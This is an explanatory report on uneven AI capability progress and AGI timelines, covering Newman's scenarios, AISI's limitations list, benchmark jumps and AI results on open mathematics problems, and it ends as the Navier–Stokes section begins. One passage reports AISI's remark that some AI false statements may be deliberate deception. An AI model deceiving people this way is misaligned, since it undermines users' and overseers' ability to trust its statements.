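# Which AI capabilities lag behind, and what their progress says about timelines

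## Background: uneven progress and the dispute over timelines

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve at different kinds of cognitive work at different speeds. This report mainly concerns large language models, which are programs that generate text and now also write software, operate computer tools and work through mathematics. A capability dimension is one kind of cognitive work, such as originating ideas or using broad context, that observers can track separately. A dimension lags when a system performs worse on it than skilled humans do, or worse than the same system does on other dimensions. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as automating most cognitive work. Much of the disagreement about timelines is over how much the lagging dimensions hold back everything else and how quickly they are catching up.

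Language models have passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of benchmarks (standard sets of problems with a common scoring rule) designed to stay hard for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts both among thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. The models have done worse on long but ordinary projects. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 describes AI capabilities as "jagged". According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the report found advanced systems impressive at mathematics, science and coding, but prone to false statements and unable to carry out lengthy projects on their own. Such findings date quickly, and even one a few months old needs checking against newer measurements.

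Part of the gap may come from the tests. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cautions that the evaluation it discusses covered precisely specified, self-contained digital tasks, whereas real work often involves more ambiguity and iteration. A system can score very well on such tasks and still do poorly at real work.

### How developers train and test the systems

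Developers first pre-train a language model by adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until it predicts an enormous body of text well. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Since 2024 they have applied it mainly to chains of reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, a program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, are called reasoning models. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program or person can check quickly and easily. Such tasks are common in mathematics and programming but not in business strategy.

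After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, so information about a particular job has to reach the model through its context window, which is the amount of text or other input it can process at once. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line, taking an action, reading the result and acting again over many steps. Researchers often measure how well agents handle long tasks by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means the time a skilled human would need.

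### Newman's two scenarios

In early 2025, Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company behind the word processor that became Google Docs, published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* on the forum LessWrong. It describes the slowest and fastest scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he could seriously defend. OpenAI had just announced striking results for o3, but Newman thought most of the older reasons for scepticism still held. He saw no obvious progress on long-term memory, and little sign that o1 and o3 improved on earlier models on questions with no clear right answer. He admitted that his evidence for the second point was thin, consisting of general impressions, half-remembered benchmarks and OpenAI's own statement that o1 mainly advanced mathematics, science and coding. He also reported a counterexample, the commentator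 Dean Ball's praise for an o1 answer about Beethoven and the construction of pianos.

In the slow scenario, larger models and more training data, which drove progress from 2018 to 2023, bring smaller and smaller gains because good data is hard to find and larger models are hard to pay for. Reasoning models keep improving, but mainly on self-contained problems with clear answers, and even there not dependably. Such problems make up only part of most jobs, and by Amdahl's law, the part of a process that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does half of someone's work a thousand times faster, that person's total output less than doubles. Tasks that take people more than a few hours are especially hard for AI because they require strategy and taste that nobody knows how to train. Agents fail to find the information they need and revise their plans badly. Fixing this takes breakthroughs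 on the scale of reasoning models or the transformer (the network design underlying modern language models), which come only every few years. AI makes the human researchers looking for these breakthroughs about twice as fast. By 2035, as far ahead as Newman projects, AI is at least as embedded in daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some companies and job markets, but it has not drastically changed the overall order of things.

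The fast scenario starts with machine-generated training data. If such data works well enough, computing power can substitute for both human-written text and human talent, and AI tools make the people who build the training systems more productive, so gains compound. Newman expected an awkward middle period in which AI would be far better than humans at self-contained mathematics and coding but still weak at tasks such as setting research agendas. Laboratories would get through it by running more experiments than ever before and benefiting from lucky finds, though human creativity would still be a bottleneck. The scenario then requires several breakthroughs. One would probably let models keep and revise their own notes and task lists, another would let them learn continuously from experience, and others would make them useful on messy problems that can't be separated from their real-world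 setting. Newman had no clear idea how that last advance might come quickly, but he thought the scenario had to assume it would.

Even on this course, Newman found AGI before the end of 2028 hard to imagine without exceptional luck. About 22 months separated GPT-4, released in March 2023, from o3, and he counted one major breakthrough in that period, the training of models on chains of reasoning. He thought AGI would need several more, so it should take at least twice as long again. This estimate depends on the count of breakthroughs, and in the comments Newman declined to defend either his notion of a breakthrough or his estimate of how many AGI would need.

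The contrast between the scenarios holds up better than the date. In both, AI produces increasingly impressive results in mathematics and programming, although in the slow scenario these are patchier in practical use. The scenarios differ on whether progress spreads to work without clear answers, to long projects and to learning from experience, and Newman based his list of indicators on those differences. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers a similar range, sorting five scenarios by whether the rate of AI progress will have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. In the slowed trajectory, AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks.

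### The proposal to trace each capability

One commenter on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* saw about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would do the vast majority of a research engineer's job at a company such as OpenAI, with at least the same effect as making the company's researchers ten times faster. The commenter asked whether that would change Newman's mind about AGI by 2030.

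A sceptic in the thread doubted that running many more small experiments would add much, arguing that progress in machine learning depends on applying the right technique to a large enough model, and that techniques that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. In the sceptic's view, the scarce inputs are computing power and research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and how to interpret results. The sceptic thought AI short of AGI could at most double the pace of progress. Another participant replied that engineering makes up most of the labour and that plenty of people have adequate taste. The participant added that it wasn't clear that AI would be terrible at insights or broader context, and that even a system merely passable at directing experiments would spare people a great deal of intervention.

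The sceptic answered that AI had stayed terrible at exactly this from GPT-3 through to o1, with roughly zero improvement. Another participant objected strongly that if the missing quality was competent, autonomous agency, progress had been massive. This participant said the best public models could now match professional programmers on tasks of about an hour, though they would still do a three-hour task badly. Asked for specifics, one participant named reliability and innovation, arguing that no language model had yet originated an innovation.

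The two sides were partly arguing about different things. An agent that fails at three-hour tasks has a low level of performance but may be improving quickly. A system that has never produced an original idea also has a low level of performance, and its rate of progress may not be measurable. Both can be true of the same model, so a single judgement about "AI progress" hides the difference.

Newman, who said his own view was closer to the sceptic's, proposed listing the important dimensions of AI capability, such as "generation of deep insights" and "taking broader context into account", and discussing the past trajectory and expected progress of each. Elsewhere in the thread, he complained that much of the debate treats capability as one quantity, as if its growth alone could be used to predict when AGI will arrive. He had already begun cataloguing these dimensions in his own essays, covering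 memory first and then insight in *How will AI get insight*.

His answer to the original question shows why the list matters for timelines. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90% of what the researchers do, and Newman suspected that this would include many of the tasks that need taste and tacit knowledge. He therefore expected any AI that produced the speed-up to be close to AGI, while his correspondent thought that something well short of AGI could suffice. Newman called this disagreement a crux, and conceded that his view rested on intuition and that he had never worked in an AI laboratory. He wrote that if systems far from AGI produced the speed-up, his picture of the world would be badly confused, but he would probably move towards shorter timelines, because it would suggest that almost all work is easy.

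### How the definition of AGI changes the forecast

Two people can agree about every capability and still give different dates for the same milestone because they define it differently. Newman's definition requires AI that could take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost, including jobs that do not exist yet. This excludes a system that costs more than the workers it would replace, however capable it is, and one that can do office work but no physical work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, requires only systems capable of automating most cognitive labour. In *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), AISI adds that such systems may exist for a considerable time before widespread automation, since adoption often lags behind invention. Forecasts for AISI's milestone should therefore normally be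 earlier than forecasts for Newman's.

Other definitions of AGI are based on mental abilities rather than the economy. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed basing the assessment of AGI on psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, with separate domains such as fluid reasoning and long-term memory. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* also uses a definition made up of separate abilities, and finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5 lose many points on reasoning, visual and auditory processing, speed, working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories. It then classifies each gap by the size of the advance needed to close it: ordinary incremental research, a "standard breakthrough" comparable to the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift comparable to pre-trained transformers. This scale is finer than Newman's, which puts transformers and reasoning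 models in one class. Moving a single ability from the first category to the third may add years to a forecaster's predicted date for AGI.

Asking about several events instead of one may also help. In *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, Zach quotes Michael Aird's suggestion that, for some decisions, knowing the order and spacing of earlier capability levels may be more useful than knowing when transformative AI will arrive.

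### The AI Security Institute's list of limitations

Newman's proposal depends on having such a list, and AISI has produced one of the more systematic attempts. For *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research unit. They concluded that, as of September 2025, AI systems lacked the general cognitive capabilities that could enable large-scale automation of cognitive labour. They identified eight limitations and, for each, gave an indicator of progress, an initial assessment of the evidence and suggestions for what further evidence would help. AISI's shorter public summary groups the findings under six headings.

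The first three headings concern types of task. AI systems had reached expert level in some domains where answers are easy to check, but did worse where checking is hard, as with strategic decisions whose consequences take years to appear and are difficult to trace to any one choice. People also kept an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, although the research organisation METR had found that the length of software tasks systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. Systems also did surprisingly badly in messy, realistic settings. In Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, for example, its Claude model ran a vending machine business and did not make a profit.

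Reliability is the fourth heading. Small errors add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, will finish a hundred-step task without error only about 37% of the time. AISI notes that false statements do not always show a lack of ability, since training may reward confident claims, and some false statements may be deliberate deception. Under adaptability, AISI discusses how systems learn the details of a job, either through the context window or through changes to their weights. Some of the experts thought AGI impossible without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. The last heading is original insight. Agents built to write scientific papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses, which matters more if, as some of the experts believe, automating AI research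 is one of the most likely routes to AGI.

AISI mostly interviewed people who believe that further scaling of language models will be enough for AGI, because it wanted to study the barriers to AGI in the relatively near future. It warns against reading the results as the full spectrum of expert opinion. Researchers who expect a change of paradigm might name more barriers, or judge the same ones much harder to overcome. Most of the experts interviewed agreed that the failure to generate original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming, and this finding is more telling because they were comparatively optimistic. Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress so far to greater computing power and expect that trend to continue, but they leave open how much of the remaining progress will require fundamental research innovation.

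## How to tell that a capability is lagging

AISI's list shows where AI systems fell short in September 2025. A forecaster using such a list has to know what kind of shortfall each entry describes.

### Level, rate and remaining distance

A capability can lag in level, rate or distance, and it may lag in one sense but not another. It lags in level if systems do worse at it than skilled humans, in rate if it improves more slowly than other capabilities, and in distance if much work still separates current systems from a stated target.

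In figures that AI Frontiers published in October 2025, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 still lagged behind people, but scores had risen 27 points in 15 months, and another ten months at that pace would close the gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did badly at avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), so a comparison of only those two models would show little progress. GPT-5 still hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. But Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less, at close to the human rate, so AI Frontiers concluded that ordinary engineering could fix the problem.

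Rates of improvement are harder to compare than levels because capability has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. A gain from 5% to 10% may take more or less work than a gain from 40% to 60%. So a claim that a capability is improving slowly means little unless its author names the scale.

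A low score can also come from a weakness the test isn't meant to measure. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test. But AI Frontiers reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same puzzles as text, so much of their apparent weakness in reasoning was probably due to poor vision.

### The dispute over zero progress

Thane Ruthenis was the sceptic in the LessWrong discussion of Newman's scenarios who saw roughly zero improvement from GPT-3 to o1. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Ruthenis named two weaknesses besides innovation and reliability: solving problems that do not fit a familiar template, and making good use of extra time. On this account, a language model retrieves the stored template closest to a problem and fills in the details, while people can also build a new model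 of the problem and correct it as they go. In Ruthenis's view, training raises a language model's scores by giving it more and better templates, but it never learns to build and correct new models as people do.

Ruthenis concluded from this that developers had in effect optimised for "legible" performance, the kind that benchmarks can capture, and had improved nothing else. AI would therefore keep improving on any neat test and always seem about to transform the world, but never do so.

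The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the evidence fitted steady progress just as well. In his hypothetical example, GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average human at innovation and reliability, GPT-3 was three worse, GPT-4 two and o1 one. Each generation improved by the same amount, but an observer would still have seen no innovations from any of them. He compared this to an epidemic. If every country that tests finds a small but exponentially growing number of infections, people in a country that does not test should assume the disease is spreading there too, even if they know nobody who is ill.

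Ruthenis accepted that models might be steadily gaining general ability but not yet have enough to impress him, though he mostly did not expect this. He and Kokotajlo had trouble finding a way to test it. Ruthenis proposed the invention of a new field of science as the test, but Kokotajlo objected that by then there would be little time to act on the answer. Another commenter suggested "anti-saturated" benchmarks, on which scores have not yet noticeably risen from zero. If Ruthenis is right, those scores should stay near zero.

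### Steady progress below a threshold

A small calculation shows how strong Kokotajlo's point is. Let a system of ability a succeed on a task of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

When a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, it succeeds half the time. In this example, the system's ability starts at 0 and rises by 1 each year, and it attempts one set of hard tasks and one set of easier ones.

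| Year | Ability | Score on hard tasks (b = 5) | Score on easier tasks (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 27% | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 95% |

Ability grows at the same rate throughout, but the score on the hard tasks gains about one point in the first year and 23 in the fifth. On a test of 50 hard problems, the system has a 71% chance of solving none in year 0 and a 40% chance in year 1. An observer could easily record two zeros in a row and conclude that ability was not growing.

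Easier tasks that draw on the same ability can reveal progress while scores on the hard tasks are still near zero. If nobody can devise an easier version on which scores improve, the case for hidden progress is much weaker.

A benchmark score can rise quickly from near zero. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. When it launched in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores are from the standard test set-up.

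FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved 13%, and in September 2026 OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had replaced the problem set with a corrected one in June 2026, so the 5% and 98% scores come from slightly different tests.

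Neither climb looks like the slow one in the table. By the same formula, the ARC-AGI-3 scores imply that ability rose by almost six units in about six months, and the FrontierMath scores imply a rise of nearly seven units in fourteen months. Part of this may reflect the tests, since on some benchmarks a small gain in ability moves the score a lot. But Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require ability to grow at a constant speed, only that a score near zero be poor evidence about what comes next, as it was in both cases.

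### Other explanations for a jump

A model's score can jump without any change to the model, because the score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and determines what it can carry over from one step to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described the effect of letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

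GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness of the kind OpenAI favoured. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% with that harness when its reasoning effort was set to none. Some of the near-zero scores in the spring may therefore have come from models losing track of their own work. That kind of harness cannot account for the whole rise, because scores also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard one.

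Training aimed at the kind of task in the test is harder to rule out. Developers had a motive for it, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published scores on ARC-AGI benchmarks in 2025 in the documents that accompany their models (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A company that wants a good score can build thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The model would then improve at such games, perhaps without improving at anything else, and its score would rise as steeply as if general ability had crossed a threshold.

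FrontierMath allows a partial check for memorised answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 hidden problems and three of the other 28. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, although eight solved problems are very few. The check also can't rule out training on similar mathematics, and it doesn't cover the much higher scores of 2026.

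For ARC-AGI-3, the recorded attempts are more informative than the total scores. In the spring, ARC Prize found that models often understood the immediate effect of an action but formed a false picture of how the game worked. It later found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. This is close to building a fresh model of the actual problem, which Ruthenis thought language models couldn't do. It counts against that part of the argument even if Astra had practised on similar games. It is much weaker evidence about the claim on innovation, because each game has rules that its designers already know and a goal that the system can reach.

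### A profile of ten abilities

A forecaster can score many abilities on a common scale instead of following one benchmark at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total score.

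| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

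The table shows both how high each capability scores and how fast its score is rising. On-the-spot reasoning rose from zero to most of the available points in about two and a half years. The score for speed did not change. AI Frontiers attributes the missing speed points largely to slow handling of images, sound and computer tools, since GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people. Long-term memory storage, or continual learning, stayed at zero, and is the only gap AI Frontiers expected to need a breakthrough.

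In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The profile therefore predates the jumps on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, and its mathematics score had already reached the maximum. The profile's ten abilities also leave out much of what Newman wanted to track, such as the ability to choose a good research question.

The total has drawn more criticism than the list. Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage and still suffer from a disabling amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile and describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among several. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds the related criticism that the evaluator still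 chooses how to adapt the tests, set the weights and combine the scores, even though the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities independently of anyone's views on AI.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that give increasing weight to low scores. Each is the mean of s^p, raised to the power 1/p, where s is a score and p is an exponent. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. The geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) and the harmonic mean (p = −1) fall sharply if even one score is very low. The paper averages the results for all p between −1 and 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

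The lower numbers also depend heavily on how one counts an ability that is missing altogether. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would give it about 39%. The choice of floor changes how close a system appears to AGI but not its profile of scores across abilities, which is a good reason to use the profile and ignore the total.

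### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes the opposite approach and tests how much a single number can capture. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using a curve like the one above. Epoch assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model one level of ability, then fits all these values together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they have no test in common. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On Epoch's list of record-setting models, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162, give or take three points.

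A single number summarizes a model's benchmark scores surprisingly well. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first such sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second accounted for much less and was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. In a separate analysis, Epoch found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category.

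Epoch offers two explanations for why capabilities improve together. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it brings gains everywhere. Or there may be many separate abilities that rise together because customers want them all and developers pay for work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, although Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation. Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the question as open.

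The size of the common factor also depends on the choice of models and tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer finds that one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence at best. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that other researchers have found one, two or three factors, and attributes the differences to changing sets of models and benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

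One capability can lag far behind others even when they all share a strong common factor, because correlation doesn't measure how fast scores rise. If one score rises by ten points a year and another by one point a year, the two correlate perfectly across successive models. Epoch makes the related point that its own data includes models released years apart, which differ on almost any task, and that this raises the correlations.

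The factor is even weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has measured. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, there is no variation to correlate with other scores, so the analysis leaves out the capabilities that lag furthest in level. People are also less likely to build benchmarks for work that can't be checked quickly. If twenty tests all depend on one ability, their scores will yield a single factor even if models do badly at untested work that depends on another ability. Kokotajlo's epidemic comparison has the same weakness, because it holds only if countries without tests resemble countries with them.

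To find out whether ability extends beyond the training material, Epoch suggested testing models on something unusual that developers are unlikely to have trained on, and seeing whether scores rise along with the index. It has since tried puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and models have improved at them. Models also do almost as well at rebuilding large software packages in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that some ability does extend beyond the training material. However, a program can check the answers in both cases, and Epoch is less sure how far the gains carry over to work that is hard to verify.

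## Original insight

An original insight is an idea of scientific or practical value that is in neither the literature nor the prompt. In 2025 most of AISI's experts saw AI's lack of such ideas as a major shortcoming. Language models have since settled open problems in mathematics, so it is hard to maintain that they never have new ideas. People still dispute how much of this work the models do themselves and whether they can do it regularly.

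Reaching an original insight takes at least four steps. A researcher notices a gap, such as an unanswered question or a result that doesn't fit, then produces candidate ideas, recognises the one worth pursuing and shows that it holds. Real research repeats these steps many times. In a discussion that the AI researcher Abram Demski started in 2025, one participant described this process in mathematics. You ask how to generalise something, think up five half-baked ideas, throw out four, find that the fifth fails too, and along the way notice a curious trick that becomes your new subject. A system may be good at one step and useless at the next. If it produces a thousand ideas but can't tell which is good, a person still has to find the good one.

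Insights also differ in what they add. Some solve a problem that somebody else posed, some combine known ideas in a new way, and a few introduce a concept that other people use in their thinking. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) describes most earlier AI discoveries, including those of the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as very hard computations on well-understood problems. It contrasts them with ideas like natural selection, which people can grasp from a verbal explanation and then build on. RAND's commentator knew of no language model that had produced such an idea, and expected experts to argue for years over whether one had, because "useful" and even "novel" are subjective. The gap has not obviously closed since. In TasteVal, a test of research taste, no labelled submission counted as "Invented".

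### The 2025 debate over novel insights

Early in 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher in AI theory, wrote that language models "have never done anything important". He thought they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and, despite memorising more than any human could, had made "precisely zero" new connections in any area of science. Demski asked for counterexamples and began with a rumour about a chemist who got stuck on one step of a synthesis and found no help online. A language model gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a different set-up, which worked. Even knowing the details, the chemist could not find anyone else discussing the idea.

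Participants offered several better-documented cases, and each met an objection. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz credited OpenAI's o1-pro with a new idea in immunotherapy, but nobody in the thread knew whether the idea worked, and one person pointed out that Unutmaz was an early tester and a known enthusiast. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of agents that generates hypotheses, gave José Penadés's team of biologists five, including one the team had already confirmed but not published. A participant then found an article indicating that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system.

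FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, was harder to dismiss. A language model wrote millions of programs, and a few of them constructed a cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions. Mathematicians were already interested in the problem, and nobody had built one that large. But people chose the problem, and an automatic search picked out the programs that worked, so the model mainly produced candidates. One critic also observed that DeepMind could not get more theorems just by continuing to run the system.

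Ghrist, Gould and Lopez wrote a mathematics paper with help from language models. The models suggested an interesting conjecture and, without access to the researchers' own proof of it, found a clearer one. The models also wrote many wrong proofs, and the researchers had to pick out the good one. A sceptic replied that people had proved the result first and that it might not have been new.

Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had invented the conjecture for that purpose. More generally, he wanted to see "conceptual knowledge production". Months later he still found the examples weak. He wrote that models might be suggesting many ideas and people reporting only the ones that work. Many stories like the chemist's would have convinced him, but a single one looked to him like luck.

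Another participant thought a language model had obviously produced an insight at some point, but found the question uninteresting because even an unreliable source is sometimes right. This participant proposed a harder test of whether any method gets a language model to generate and recognise genuine insights, on its own, at least as often as human scientists do. Demski objected that this was a different claim from Wyeth's. One clear case refutes a theory that something never happens, whereas the harder test concerns how often insights occur and who recognises them. A researcher who did get occasional insights from language models said that this happened only after he had done 90% of the work of setting up the problem, so those insights would count for very little under the harder test.

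### Stored templates or new models of the problem

If Thane Ruthenis is right that language models only fit stored templates to problems, we should expect their poor record on original insight. They should do well when given a problem whose wording points to a suitable template, but badly at noticing a gap or forming a concept, because no template exists yet.

Demski doubted this because he thought that training a model to predict text gives it a picture of the world pieced together from scattered information, which could include facts that appear in no document. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions. Models trained on single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define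 the function behind them and compute its inverse. Demski conceded that the set-ups were artificial and that people already knew the answers. The Paris result also does not quite refute Ruthenis, because the model already had plenty of information about Paris and only had to work out that it applied.

The participant who described mathematicians' half-baked ideas also replied that human insight involves a lot of trial and error too. If a model supplies candidate ideas and a person filters them, the two have produced the insight together. People who give the human all the credit will see no progress until a model can do every step, and then be surprised by a sudden jump.

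A third reply was that a model could learn to pose problems as a side effect of being trained to solve them. If developers rewarded a model for solving open mathematical problems, with a program checking the proofs, it would fail at most of them until it learned to try simpler cases and related questions, some of which would be new. Critics answered that an ability does not appear just because it would be useful. Evolution has not produced telepathy, for example, though it would help animals deal with one another.

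Research mathematics tests the template argument better than the games in ARC-AGI-3 do, because nobody knows the answers in advance.

### Open problems in mathematics

In an early claim of success, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who maintains the website that lists the problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful but didn't show original insight.

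The results from 2026 are different. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August, lists three that settled questions from lists mathematicians had already drawn up. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem from Ben Green's list of 100. OpenAI's Astra answered half of another problem on Green's list by constructing a non-sofic group, meaning a group that finite sets of permutations cannot approximate. Any of these results would have met Wyeth's condition about open conjectures, so his claim that language models had never done anything important no longer holds.

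The non-sofic group was one of ten results that OpenAI announced for Astra in the summer. The proofs were in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model's reasoning. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE notes. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported them.

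People had also chosen the problems. Zvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier was asking the right question and letting the model work. One of the people he quotes says that two models already in use, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable, had since proved in ordinary chats that non-sofic groups exist. So models may have had the ability for some time before anyone used it. However, whoever set up these later attempts had the advantage of already knowing that the problem was within a model's reach.

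METR quotes several announcements in which the person writing the prompt had no special expertise. Anthropic, for example, says that a staff member who is not a mathematician got a result related to the Riemann hypothesis by telling Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. METR warns that expertise can still enter through the choice of problem, the training and the checking of solutions. How to divide the credit is unsettled enough that in September 2026 Epoch AI changed the policy on human-AI collaborations for *Open Problems*, its collection of unsolved problems with automatic checkers.

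Announcements like these also leave out the failures. To correct for this, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives every model the same problems. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems then open on his website, for their mathematical interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AI systems tested at launch, solved two problems (3%).

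By OpenAI's account, the same model solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, where the problem writers already knew the answers. The comparison is a little unfair to Astra. Bloom picked his problems in August, after people had spent months trying AI systems on the Erdős list, so any that a model had already solved were excluded. And $300 is a small budget for an open problem. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by about the end of October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. That count doesn't measure AI performance, but it suggests that many of the problems were closer to being solved than you would expect from the 3% result. The tested models can't have memorised the solutions, because their training data ends before the first one appeared.

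### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent claim came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down. The proof starts from smooth motion and constructs a vortex that tightens and spins faster until speeds grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer.

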